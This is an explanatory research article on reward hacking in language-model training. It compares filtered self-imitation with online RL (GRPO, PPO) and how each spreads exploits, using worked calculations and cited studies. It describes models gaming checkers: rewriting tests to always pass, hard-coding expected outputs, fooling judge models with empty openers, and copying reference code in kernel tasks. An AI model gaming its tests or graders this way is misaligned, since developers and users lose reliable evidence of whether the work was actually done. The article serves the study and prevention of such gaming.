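# Reward hacking under filtered self-imitation and online reinforcement learning on the same tasks

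## Two ways to train a model on what a checker accepts

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. Language models have many opportunities to do this because developers now train them on large numbers of tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or coding problems with unit tests (short programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare the results). A checker is whatever determines whether an answer counts, or how much reward it earns. Checkers include unit tests, answer keys, reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings) and judging models (language models that grade answers). An exploit, or hack, is an answer that the checker accepts or rewards although it does not do the intended task. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers a wrong program that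 passes incomplete tests by luck as well as one that deletes the tests.

A developer with a model, a set of tasks and a checker can train the model in two ways. In filtered self-imitation, the model answers the tasks, the checker discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate the remaining answers. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model answers a few tasks, the checker scores the answers, and the developer immediately makes a small update to the model, then repeats the process with the updated model. Both methods train the model on its own answers, and both treat an exploit that the checker accepts as a success. But they use the checker's results differently, so exploits may spread faster under one method than the other, even with the same tasks and checker.

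### One round of filtered self-imitation

Take 1,000 coding tasks. A round of filtered self-imitation, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, runs as follows.

1. Sample k answers to each task, with enough randomness that they differ. With k = 4 this gives 4,000 answers.
2. Run the checker on every answer.
3. Keep the accepted answers and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, raising the probability of each one, token by token, given its task.

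In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on 1,024 mathematics problems per iteration, with four answers per problem. The fourth step is ordinary supervised learning, which developers also use to train a model to copy human-written solutions. The checker's verdict only determines which answers are kept, so fine-tuning treats an exploit that passes exactly like a real solution. If the checker gives a graded score instead of a verdict, the usual variant keeps the highest-scoring answer to each task.

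Expert iteration repeats this round, each time sampling from the model that the previous round produced. Versions differ in which model they fine-tune. Xiong and colleagues point out that STaR, a closely related method from 2022, samples answers from the latest model but retrains from the original pretrained model each round.

### One step of online reinforcement learning

A step of online RL works on a small batch of tasks.

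1. Sample a group of answers to each task from the current model.
2. Score every answer with the checker, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, meaning how far its score lies above or below what one would expect on that task.
4. Update the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to its size.

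The next step samples afresh from the updated model, and a run strings together hundreds of such steps or more.

Two algorithms dominate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which alternates between sampling a batch and making several passes of updates over it. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the model that produced the batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the second network that PPO trains to predict the expected score and instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

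GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed answer gets about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) discuss this case in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Filtered self-imitation also gets no training signal from a task when every answer fails, but it still trains on the answers when they all pass.

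### Four differences between the procedures

*DeepSeekMath* puts both procedures into one formula. Each answer contributes the change to the model's parameters that would make it more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient under filtered self-imitation is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and under GRPO it is essentially the advantage. The two procedures can then be compared on where the answers come from, what coefficient rejected answers get, how many times each answer counts, and how much weight each task gets.

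Filtered self-imitation and online reinforcement learning differ in how often they sample from an updated model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who trained Meta's chat models with both methods, described this difference in *Llama 2* as one of depth. Each PPO sample comes from a model that already includes the previous update, while filtered self-imitation draws a whole dataset from one fixed model. They added that repeated rounds made the difference "less pronounced". They also described filtered self-imitation as having more breadth, since it explores K samples per prompt where their PPO drew one. Breadth no longer distinguishes the two methods, because online training now often uses many samples per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more than PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Depth still matters, as *DeepSeekMath*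 found in a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It compared fine-tuning on accepted answers from the fixed starting model with fine-tuning on accepted answers from the model as it changed. The two performed similarly early on, but the continually resampled version later became clearly more accurate. The test measured accuracy on mathematics, not exploits, but it is natural to infer that resampling affects exploits too. An exploit that becomes more probable at one online step can appear more often at the next, whereas under filtered self-imitation that increase can't appear until the next round.

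**Treatment of failed answers.** Filtered self-imitation ignores failures, while GRPO makes them less probable. Xiong and colleagues found that this difference mattered less for accuracy than many researchers had assumed. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an improved form of filtered self-imitation with PPO-style clipping averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Training only on accepted answers brought faster gains at first, but it quickly narrowed the range of answers the model produced, and GRPO overtook it. Again, the direct comparison covers only accuracy. Neither method discourages an exploit that the checker accepts. GRPO's negative updates apply to whatever failed, including botched exploits and honest attempts that came close.

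**How often a sample is reused.** Reuse varies within each family as well as between them. PPO makes several passes over each batch, whereas GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* makes a single update before sampling again. Filtered self-imitation commonly makes several passes over the kept set, and some versions also keep answers from earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues at first trained each version only on samples from the previous one. After noticing that some abilities had declined, such as rhyming in poems, they began adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. An exploit that scored well in the first round could therefore still be in the training data several rounds later.

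**How tasks are weighted.** The acceptance rate, p, is the fraction of sampled answers that the checker accepts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that each method optimizes a different function of p, averaged over tasks. The function is close to log p for filtered self-imitation, p itself for REINFORCE (the simplest online method), and close to the arcsine of the square root of p for GRPO. The slope of each function determines how much weight a small gain in p receives. A gain on a hard task with p = 1% receives 50 times as much weight as the same gain on an easier task with p = 50% under filtered self-imitation, about 5 times as much under GRPO, and the same weight under REINFORCE.

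The factor of 50 is an upper limit, because a round skips any task with no accepted answer. With four samples, a task at p = 1% yields an accepted answer only about 4% of the time, and the factor falls to about 2. The logarithm also applies only if the update averages over each task's accepted answers. If the developer pools all accepted answers and counts each once, easy tasks supply more of them, and at the first update the weighting is the same as REINFORCE's. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p, and say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions. Weighting could matter for exploits if exploits are more common on hard tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in one set of logic puzzles, where they counted 40 exploits in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest across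 all the models they tested. Neither paper tested whether changing the weighting affects exploits, so the connection is inferred.

Developers also combine the two procedures. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO, then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples that included the model's own filtered answers, then trained with GRPO again. Exploits learned in one stage can pass into the next, so it is hard to tell from a finished model which method spread them. A controlled comparison has to run the procedures separately, with equal budgets for sampling and updating.

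### Three kinds of exploit

Test tampering means changing or bypassing the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment for it, *Countdown-Code*, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so instead of filling in the expression honestly, it can rewrite the test to always return True. It can also change the target to a number it can reach, which defeats the test and also counts here as tampering. In larger coding environments, tampering includes deleting assertions, overwriting the scoring function, and ending the program early with a code that signals success.

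Special-casing leaves the tests unchanged and produces the expected outputs only for the inputs they check. For example, a model asked for a function that sorts lists, and shown a test that expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2], can write a function that always returns [1, 2, 3]. Models did something equivalent outside ordinary coding, in the puzzles of Helff and colleagues. In these puzzles, the model sees trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must state the rule, for instance that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Some models instead listed the label of each train. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output gave the right labels for those trains.

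Judge exploitation means getting a high score from a reward model or judging model without doing better work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case, discovered when an online RL run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and the judging model kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a more elaborate case from RL experiments, in which an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions and the judging model then accepted wrong results.

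### Acceptance rate, exploit rate and hacked share

Three quantities describe how far exploits have spread, and they can move in different directions. The acceptance rate, p, is the fraction of sampled answers that the checker accepts. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits. The exploit rate is the fraction of all sampled answers that are exploits, which equals p times q. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define p and q this way in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

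Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 2% are exploits and 78% fail. Then p is 22%, the exploit rate is 2%, and q is 2/22, or 9.1%. The other rows of the table give three hypothetical results of training the same model.

| State of the model | Correct | Exploits | Failed | p | Exploit rate | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 78% | 22% | 2% | 9.1% |
| Mostly better at the task | 60% | 4% | 36% | 64% | 4% | 6.3% |
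| Worse at the task | 8% | 2% | 90% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Exploits in place of solutions | 2% | 20% | 78% | 22% | 20% | 90.9% |

In the second row, the exploit rate has doubled while q has fallen. Someone using this model would meet twice as many exploits as before, but exploits would make up a smaller share of a fine-tuning set filtered from its answers. Moya and colleagues state formally that q can fall while the probability of a hack grows. In the third row, the model produces no more exploits than at the start, but they make up a fifth of what the checker accepts. A paper that reports only one of the two figures can therefore make the same training run look harmless or alarming, depending on which one it reports. The last row has the same p as the first, and since average reward on a pass-or-fail checker equals p, the reward curve would show no change.

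The gap between the two exploit figures depends on p, the share of answers that pass. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers to their number puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the test, and found that about 1.2% of those were hacks. This 1.2% is a measured value of q, although the answers were meant to train other models, not o4-mini itself. Because nearly all the answers passed, the exploit rate was almost equal to q. On hard tasks, where p may be a few percent, q can be large even when the exploit rate is well under 1%.

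Khalifa and colleagues could measure q because arithmetic gave them a second, exact check that the model could not edit. Ordinary training has no such check. Moya and colleagues proved that a developer cannot tell from a complete record of training alone, including every prompt, answer and verdict, whether any accepted answer is a hack, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. To learn q, a developer needs outside information about correctness, such as hidden tests or a human audit of some accepted answers.

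## How each method changes the share of exploits among accepted answers

On one coding task, a model might write a correct program 20% of the time, exploit the tests 2% of the time and otherwise fail. Its acceptance rate p is then 22% and its hacked share q is 9.1%, as in the first row of the table above. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how filtered self-imitation and online RL each change q. Numbers below without a source are illustrative calculations of this kind, not experimental results.

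### An ideal filter on one task

Let g be the probability of a correct answer and h the probability of an exploit, so that p = g + h and q = h/p. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and every exploit, the developer samples a huge number of answers, and fine-tuning continues until the model reproduces the accepted answers in exactly their observed proportions. The new model is then the old one conditioned on acceptance. Each rejected answer drops to probability zero, and each accepted answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before:

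new g = g/p = 1 − q

new h = h/p = q

In the example, correct answers rise from 20% to 90.9% and exploits from 2% to 9.1%. The exploit rate more than quadruples, but q stays the same because the filter multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A second round changes nothing, since the checker already accepts every answer.

The filter favors exploits if the checker accepts them more reliably than correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, report that rule-based mathematics checkers recognize only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. If a checker rejected 10% of correct answers at random and accepted every exploit, the ratio of exploits to correct answers would grow by 11% per round, and a ratio of 1:10 would become about 1:3.5 after ten rounds. But wrong rejections usually have consistent causes, such as unexpected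 notation. A model can learn the accepted notation in a round or two, and the bias then fades.

### Online RL on the same task

The effect of online RL on q depends on how each update spreads across the possible answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed two versions. In one, each update carries a penalty for moving away from the current model, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Such an update multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For small steps this gives the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, in which each type grows or shrinks according to how its fitness compares with the population average:

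growth rate of an answer = its reward − average reward

On a pass-or-fail checker, the average reward is p. Correct answers and exploits both earn 1, so their shares both grow at the rate 1 − p and the ratio between them stays fixed. The share of failed answers shrinks to zero. Online RL of this kind therefore ends with the same mix as the ideal filter, 90.9% correct answers and 9.1% exploits.

Plain gradient ascent gives a different result. Language models produce probabilities with a softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores (logits) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that every possible answer has its own logit. The expected update to an answer's logit is then its probability times its advantage, because the model samples common answers more often and so reinforces them more often. Subtracting the update for the correct answer from the update for the exploit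 gives

rate of change of log(h/g) = (h − g)(1 − p)

The more common accepted answer gains share from the rarer one, even though the checker scores them equally. If the task has one correct answer, one exploit and one failing answer, with the starting probabilities in the example, q falls from 9.1% to 2.1% by the time acceptance reaches 88%. If the starting probabilities of the correct answer and the exploit are swapped, q rises from 90.9% to 97.9%. The ideal filter would have left q unchanged in both cases. Rad and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the accepted answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all of the probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens on a single task, but not the path the probabilities follow.

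Whether an exploit gains share here depends on the probability of each individual answer, not the total probability of its category. There may be many ways to write a correct program, while an exploit may be one short line that ends the program with a success code. If the 20% of correct answers consists of 20 programs at 1% each, an exploit at 2% is the most common accepted answer, so it gains share even though correct answers are ten times as common in total.

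### When answers share parameters

In a real network answers don't have separate logits. They share parameters, so reinforcing a correct program also changes the probability of exploits. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for this general case, assuming that training follows the exact gradient of the reward in tiny steps and that the checker never rejects a correct answer. For each group of answers (correct, hacked and rejected), they take the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the group fastest. Call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N. The hacked share grows exactly when

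(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot product on the left is what they call correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favor correct answers over failures also favor hacks over correct answers. Suppose most failures are programs that crash, and programs with hard-coded outputs almost never crash. Learning to avoid crashes would then make correct programs more likely and hard-coded ones more likely still. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it pushes down the ratio of hacks to correct answers.

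The other term is hack bias. Hacks make up a fraction q of the accepted answers, so they contribute that fraction of the push toward accepted answers. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the three directions stay the same, so a growing hacked share can speed up its own growth. But the directions change during training, so the condition describes one moment and does not guarantee that growth will continue.

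The separate-logit example is a special case of this condition. With one answer of each type, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only when q exceeds 50%, which matches the earlier rule that the more common answer gains.

The model can give more correct answers even as q rises, if p rises enough. If p goes from 50% to 60% while q goes from 30% to 40%, correct answers rise from 35% to 36% of all samples. If q goes to 45% instead, they fall to 33%. Moya and colleagues proved that reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment, the growing hacked share reduces correct answers by more than higher acceptance increases them.

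The simulations used contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy sees a random context, chooses one answer and receives a reward. The initial hacked share was set by hand. Starting from 50%, correctness fell throughout the run. From 30%, it rose at first and then fell. From 10%, correctness and reward both improved. In the run that started at 30%, q rose along with acceptance, but in the three-answer softmax example it falls from any starting point below 50%. The hacks in that simulation must have had some further advantage, such as sharing features with other accepted answers.

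Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint passed without doing the task. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model reproduced the mixture before GRPO began, about half of the answers that passed an ideal filter would have been correct. Moya and colleagues did not train a model on filtered answers, so the comparison between 2.2% and about 50% is an inference.

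Their condition also applies to the start of filtered fine-tuning. On one task, the first small step of fine-tuning on accepted answers points in the same direction as the reward gradient, because both raise the probability of the current model's answers that the checker accepts. The methods then diverge because the filtered dataset keeps its original q as the model changes, and further fine-tuning pulls the model back toward that value. In the separate-logit example, fine-tuning first pushes q below 9.1% and then returns it to 9.1% as the fit becomes complete, so a developer who stops early gets a model with q below 9.1%.

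Because the dataset stays fixed during a round, it should slow the spread of exploits where online updates would favor them, as in the digit task. But it should also preserve rare exploits that online updates would have eliminated, as in the softmax example with q at 9.1%. So neither method always spreads exploits faster, even on a single task with a pass-or-fail checker.

### Random errors and reliable exploits

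Rad and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about faulty checkers. They describe a checker by Youden's index, J, which is the chance that it accepts a correct answer (its true-positive rate) minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one (its false-positive rate). If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Errors that leave J positive therefore change how quickly the model learns but not where it ends up.

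They tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Even when J was positive, noise lowered the accuracy reached within the length of the runs. Gupta and Joshi list the results at J = 0.3 as 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% for a clean checker. Other work in their survey also found that models can withstand a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and it reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

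Exploits that pass every time are a different kind of error, because the checker always accepts the same wrong answers. In the running example, 80% of the answers are wrong and the checker has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so J is 0.975. If J stayed there, wrong answers would disappear almost as fast as under a perfect checker. But as training removes the failures, exploits make up more of the remaining wrong answers, and the false-positive rate climbs. Under replicator dynamics, the process ends with 9.1% of answers wrong, all of them exploits that the checker accepts. J is then zero, so further training has no effect. The J measured at the start therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction of change at each moment.

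The same contrast appears in filtered self-imitation. Two checkers might each accept 2.5% of the wrong answers in the example, one at random and the other because a particular exploit always works. After one ideal round, both produce a model that is wrong 9.1% of the time. With the random checker, a second round cuts this to about 0.25%, because the first round's wrong answers were accepted by chance and most are now rejected. With the reliable exploit, it stays at 9.1%. Measuring q once cannot distinguish the two cases.

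When answers share parameters, the sign of J can give the wrong direction of change even at a given moment. In the experiments of Moya and colleagues, the checker accepted every correct answer, so J was positive as long as the checker rejected at least one wrong answer. Correctness still fell in the bandit runs that started at 50% and, eventually, in those that started at 30%.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Their clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted specific errors in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it rewarded the opener "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to rely on a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage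 rose with the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much the trigger improved its reward. An exploit that works half the time increases reward only on tasks where honest attempts succeed less than half the time.

### Graded scores

So far, a correct answer and an exploit have earned the same reward. Many checkers give graded scores, and an exploit may score higher than honest work. Online RL often includes a KL penalty with strength β that discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. It follows that

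new exploit-to-honest ratio = old ratio × exp(reward gap/β)

With a gap of 0.2 and β of 0.05, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, which turns a ratio of 1:10 into about 5.5:1. Doubling β to 0.1 reduces the multiplier to 7.4 and the ratio to 0.74:1. These figures assume that optimization runs to completion, and an actual run may stop well short of them. If the developer replaces the score with a pass mark that both kinds of answer meet, the gap is zero and the ratio remains 1:10 for any β.

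Filtering is neutral only if it uses such a pass mark. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of four answers to each task will keep an exploit whenever at least one of the four is an exploit. Starting from 1:10, the exploit share rises from 9.1% to 32% in one round. With k samples per task, the share can grow at most k-fold per round. The exponential multiplier in online RL depends on β and the size of the gap, so it has no such limit.

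GRPO can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. If seven honest answers in a group of eight get the same score and one exploit scores slightly higher, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest answer gets −0.38. These values are the same whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.02, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the gap. The update therefore makes the seven honest answers less likely, even though they are correct. If answers were scored only as pass or fail and all eight passed, every advantage would be zero.

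*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a score that could produce such gaps. They used GRPO to train models to write CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch implementation, and an incorrect one earned nothing. An honest kernel that runs at half the speed of PyTorch therefore scores 0.8, while an answer that merely calls the PyTorch code runs at about full speed and scores about 1.3 if the checker doesn't catch it. A filter that checked only correctness would have treated the two answers alike. They also set the KL penalty to zero to let the model move freely, so no penalty for moving away from a reference model limited the effect of the gap in scores.

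### Tasks the model rarely solves

Exploits have their greatest advantage where honest attempts usually fail. Baronio and colleagues saw this in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model often copied the reference implementation, or wrapped it in code that would fall back on the reference after an error, and it failed to learn the task. They argue that when the model can't write a working kernel, the hacked kernels are probably the only ones with a positive reward, and "get disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization".

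If GRPO samples eight answers per task, for example, and a checker passes m of them and fails the rest, normalization gives each passing answer an advantage of √((8 − m)/m).

| Answers that pass, of 8 | Advantage of each | Total positive weight under GRPO | Answers added to a pooled filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

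Under GRPO, a task with one success gets as much total positive weight as a task with seven. A plain filter that pools all accepted answers gives the second task seven times the weight of the first. If the one success on the hard task is an exploit and the seven on the easy task are honest, the exploit accounts for half of the positive weight under GRPO but only an eighth of the filtered dataset. In the single-turn training of Baronio and colleagues, which used 16 answers per task, a lone rewarded answer would get an advantage of 3.87 whatever its score.

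This only partly supports their explanation. If the only accepted answers to a task are exploits, a filter also trains only on exploits for that task. Normalization changes how much the task counts relative to others, and a filter that gives every task equal weight has a similar effect. Baronio and colleagues did not run GRPO without normalization to isolate its contribution. Hacking still occurred after they switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B. On tasks that required combining several operations in one kernel, the model combined the simple ones and left the computationally intensive ones to PyTorch. The researchers responded with stricter checks that gave zero reward to any answer using PyTorch's functional operators.

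Hard tasks also break the assumption that made the ideal filter neutral, which was that a model trained on correct answers can then produce them reliably. On a hard task, the model may learn only to attempt the task honestly, not to solve it. In the running example, the model makes an honest attempt 98% of the time, and about 20% of those attempts pass. After one round of filtering, it copies its training data and uses the exploit 9.1% of the time. If its honest attempts still pass only 20% of the time, exploits rise from 9.1% to 33% of accepted answers, even though the checker treats correct answers and exploits equally. Online RL creates the same pressure gradually, because the exploit always passes and most honest attempts fail. Under either method, q is more likely to stay constant if the model is learning to solve the task, which may be one reason a stronger base model helps. Results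 from a mixture of easy and hard tasks also depend on how many accepted answers each task supplies.

### What penalizing failures adds

With an exact gradient, GRPO's penalty on failed answers, which filtered self-imitation lacks, does not change the direction of the update. Moya and colleagues show that raising the probability of accepted answers moves the parameters in the same direction as lowering the probability of rejected answers, since the two probabilities must sum to one. In the separate-logit model, lowering the logit of a failed answer multiplies the probability of every other answer by the same factor, so the penalty itself does not change the ratio of exploits to correct answers.

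On average, GRPO strengthens a strategy if its pass rate is higher than the model's overall acceptance rate. Filtering favors the strategy under exactly the same condition, because the strategy then makes up a larger share of the accepted answers than of all the samples. A reliable exploit therefore gains under both methods on a hard task, while a clumsy one that usually breaks the program loses under both.

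The two methods differ when groups are small and training takes finite steps. If a group contains one successful exploit and seven failed honest attempts, GRPO reinforces the exploit and makes the seven honest attempts less likely, while the filtered dataset gains the exploit and discards the rest. Baronio and colleagues noticed this problem in their kernel training. Many kernels needed only a small syntax or compilation fix to work but still earned zero, which made the model less likely to write them. Penalizing near misses can thus help an exploit indirectly, by making the honest approach less common before the model has learned to do it well.

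Penalizing a failed answer also shifts probability to everything else the model might write, including exploits too rare to have been sampled yet. Filtered fine-tuning on a finite sample tends instead to concentrate probability on the answers in the dataset. Rad and colleagues found a related effect among failures. In their model, the most common wrong answers lose probability to rarer ones, so the remaining failures become more varied. They did not test whether this variety leads a model to exploits.

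### Measuring the pressure on exploits

These effects can act at the same time, and in a large network no one can calculate them from first principles. An alternative is to measure how each update changes the exploit rate. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that tracks a population's average trait across generations. Give each answer a trait score s, for instance 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. Let ω be the probability of the answer after the update divided by its probability before. The average trait level then changes by

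change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the update favors answers that have the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, which can occur when s measures something inside the network. It is zero for exploits, because a program that deletes its tests is an exploit whichever version of the model wrote it. As a check, the ideal filter in the running example has ω = 1/0.22 = 4.55 for accepted answers and ω = 0 for rejected ones. The covariance is then 0.02 × 4.55 − 0.02 = 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points, which matches the rise from 2% to 9.1%.

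Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a simulated GRPO policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on the quality of an answer, and the trait was correlated with quality but was not itself rewarded. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, an effect they call hitchhiking. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correctness. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. On separate questions with wrong suggestions, they measured how much changing the suggestion shifted the model's answers. The changes they estimated from ω closely matched those measured directly from fresh samples.

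The Price equation shows how much an update favored exploits but doesn't identify the cause, such as a graded reward or shared features. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, attempts to quantify the causes too. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework across several RL pipelines and hope that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address those pressures at the source.

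A variant of the Price calculation would be more useful for comparing filtered self-imitation with online RL than the exploit rate alone. Dividing the average ω of the exploits by the average ω of the correct answers gives the factor by which training multiplied the ratio of exploits to correct answers. A value of 1 means that q stayed the same, as under the ideal filter, and a value above 1 means that q grew. A researcher could calculate this for both methods from the same starting model and the same sampled answers if they can tell which accepted answers are exploits, which is possible on tasks with a deliberately planted loophole.

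## Direct comparisons on tasks with a known loophole

Researchers who plant a loophole can train the same model both ways, count exploits and compare q. Few studies come close to doing this. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It found that continued online RL spread exploits much further than one round of filtered self-imitation, but the two runs differed in more than the method.

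### What a matched comparison must hold equal

Both runs should start from the same model and use the same tasks and checker. Ideally they also draw the same number of answers, make the same number of updates and end equally far from the starting model, but matching one of these quantities often makes another differ. Suppose GRPO makes 300 updates, each using 32 tasks with eight answers per task, for a total of 76,800 answers. Filtered self-imitation with the same number of samples draws all 76,800 from the starting model. If the checker accepts 2% of them, 1,536 remain, enough for only 24 updates of 64 answers each. Reaching 300 updates would take more than twelve passes over the same answers, by which time the model may have memorized them. Drawing more answers would avoid the repetition, but the two runs would no longer use the same number of samples.

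Equal numbers of updates don't guarantee that two methods move a model equally far either, because step sizes differ. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for fine-tuning on filtered answers than for GRPO. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence from the starting model. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes earlier research in which models forgot more the further they moved by this measure. If exploit rates also depend on distance, a method could look safer only because it changed the model less. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on solutions from another source appears to shift a model further than online RL does. A model's own filtered answers should shift it less than that, since it was already fairly likely to write them, but a careful comparison would measure the distance. Plotting q against samples, updates,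 KL divergence and acceptance rate would be more informative than comparing two finished models.

Even a well-matched pair of runs leaves open which part of the method made the difference. Two studies of other questions suggest how to separate the parts. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to verify code, gave filtered imitation new samples after every update, so that it differed from GRPO mainly in ignoring failed answers. The result depended heavily on the filter, with a score of 51.2 when training on every accepted answer and 67.2 when using at most five per group. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the imitation objective fixed and varied how often the model was resampled. One version sampled continually and learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. The other collected a fixed dataset, trained on it for one pass and repeated this seven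 times, for a total equivalent to 350 steps. It shortened its reasoning only modestly and became much less accurate. Neither study counted exploits, but the same designs would work on a task with a loophole.

The choice of online algorithm matters too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on the same exploitable reward with GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. At 2 billion parameters, GRPO resisted exploitation far better than the other two. At 8 billion, DAPO did about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than RLOO. The paper's explanation is that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards. But that normalization also magnifies small differences in score, as in the kernel-writing example above, so GRPO may not be safer under every checker.

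Finally, pooling answers across tasks can make q rise even when it is unchanged on every task. Suppose a model passes task A 80% of the time, always honestly, and task B 4% of the time, using an exploit in half of those cases. Across both tasks, exploits make up 2.4% of accepted answers. An ideal filter raises acceptance to 100% on each task and leaves q at 0% on A and 50% on B, but pooled q rises to 25% because task B now supplies half of the accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, calculated that ideal filtering would raise pooled q by 5.7 percentage points in their experiments for this reason alone, so they calculated q for each task before averaging.

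### Labeling the exploits

If the loophole is an answer leaked in the prompt, researchers can swap in a wrong answer and run the model again. A success counts as honest if the model still answers correctly with the wrong hint, and as an exploit if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues adopted this test and the leaked-answer tasks from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). The test works only for loopholes the researcher already knows about, and it can mistake honest answers for exploits. A model that ignores hints and solves a problem 60% of the time will fail a second attempt 40% of the time by chance. A wrong hint may also mislead a model that was trying to solve the problem.

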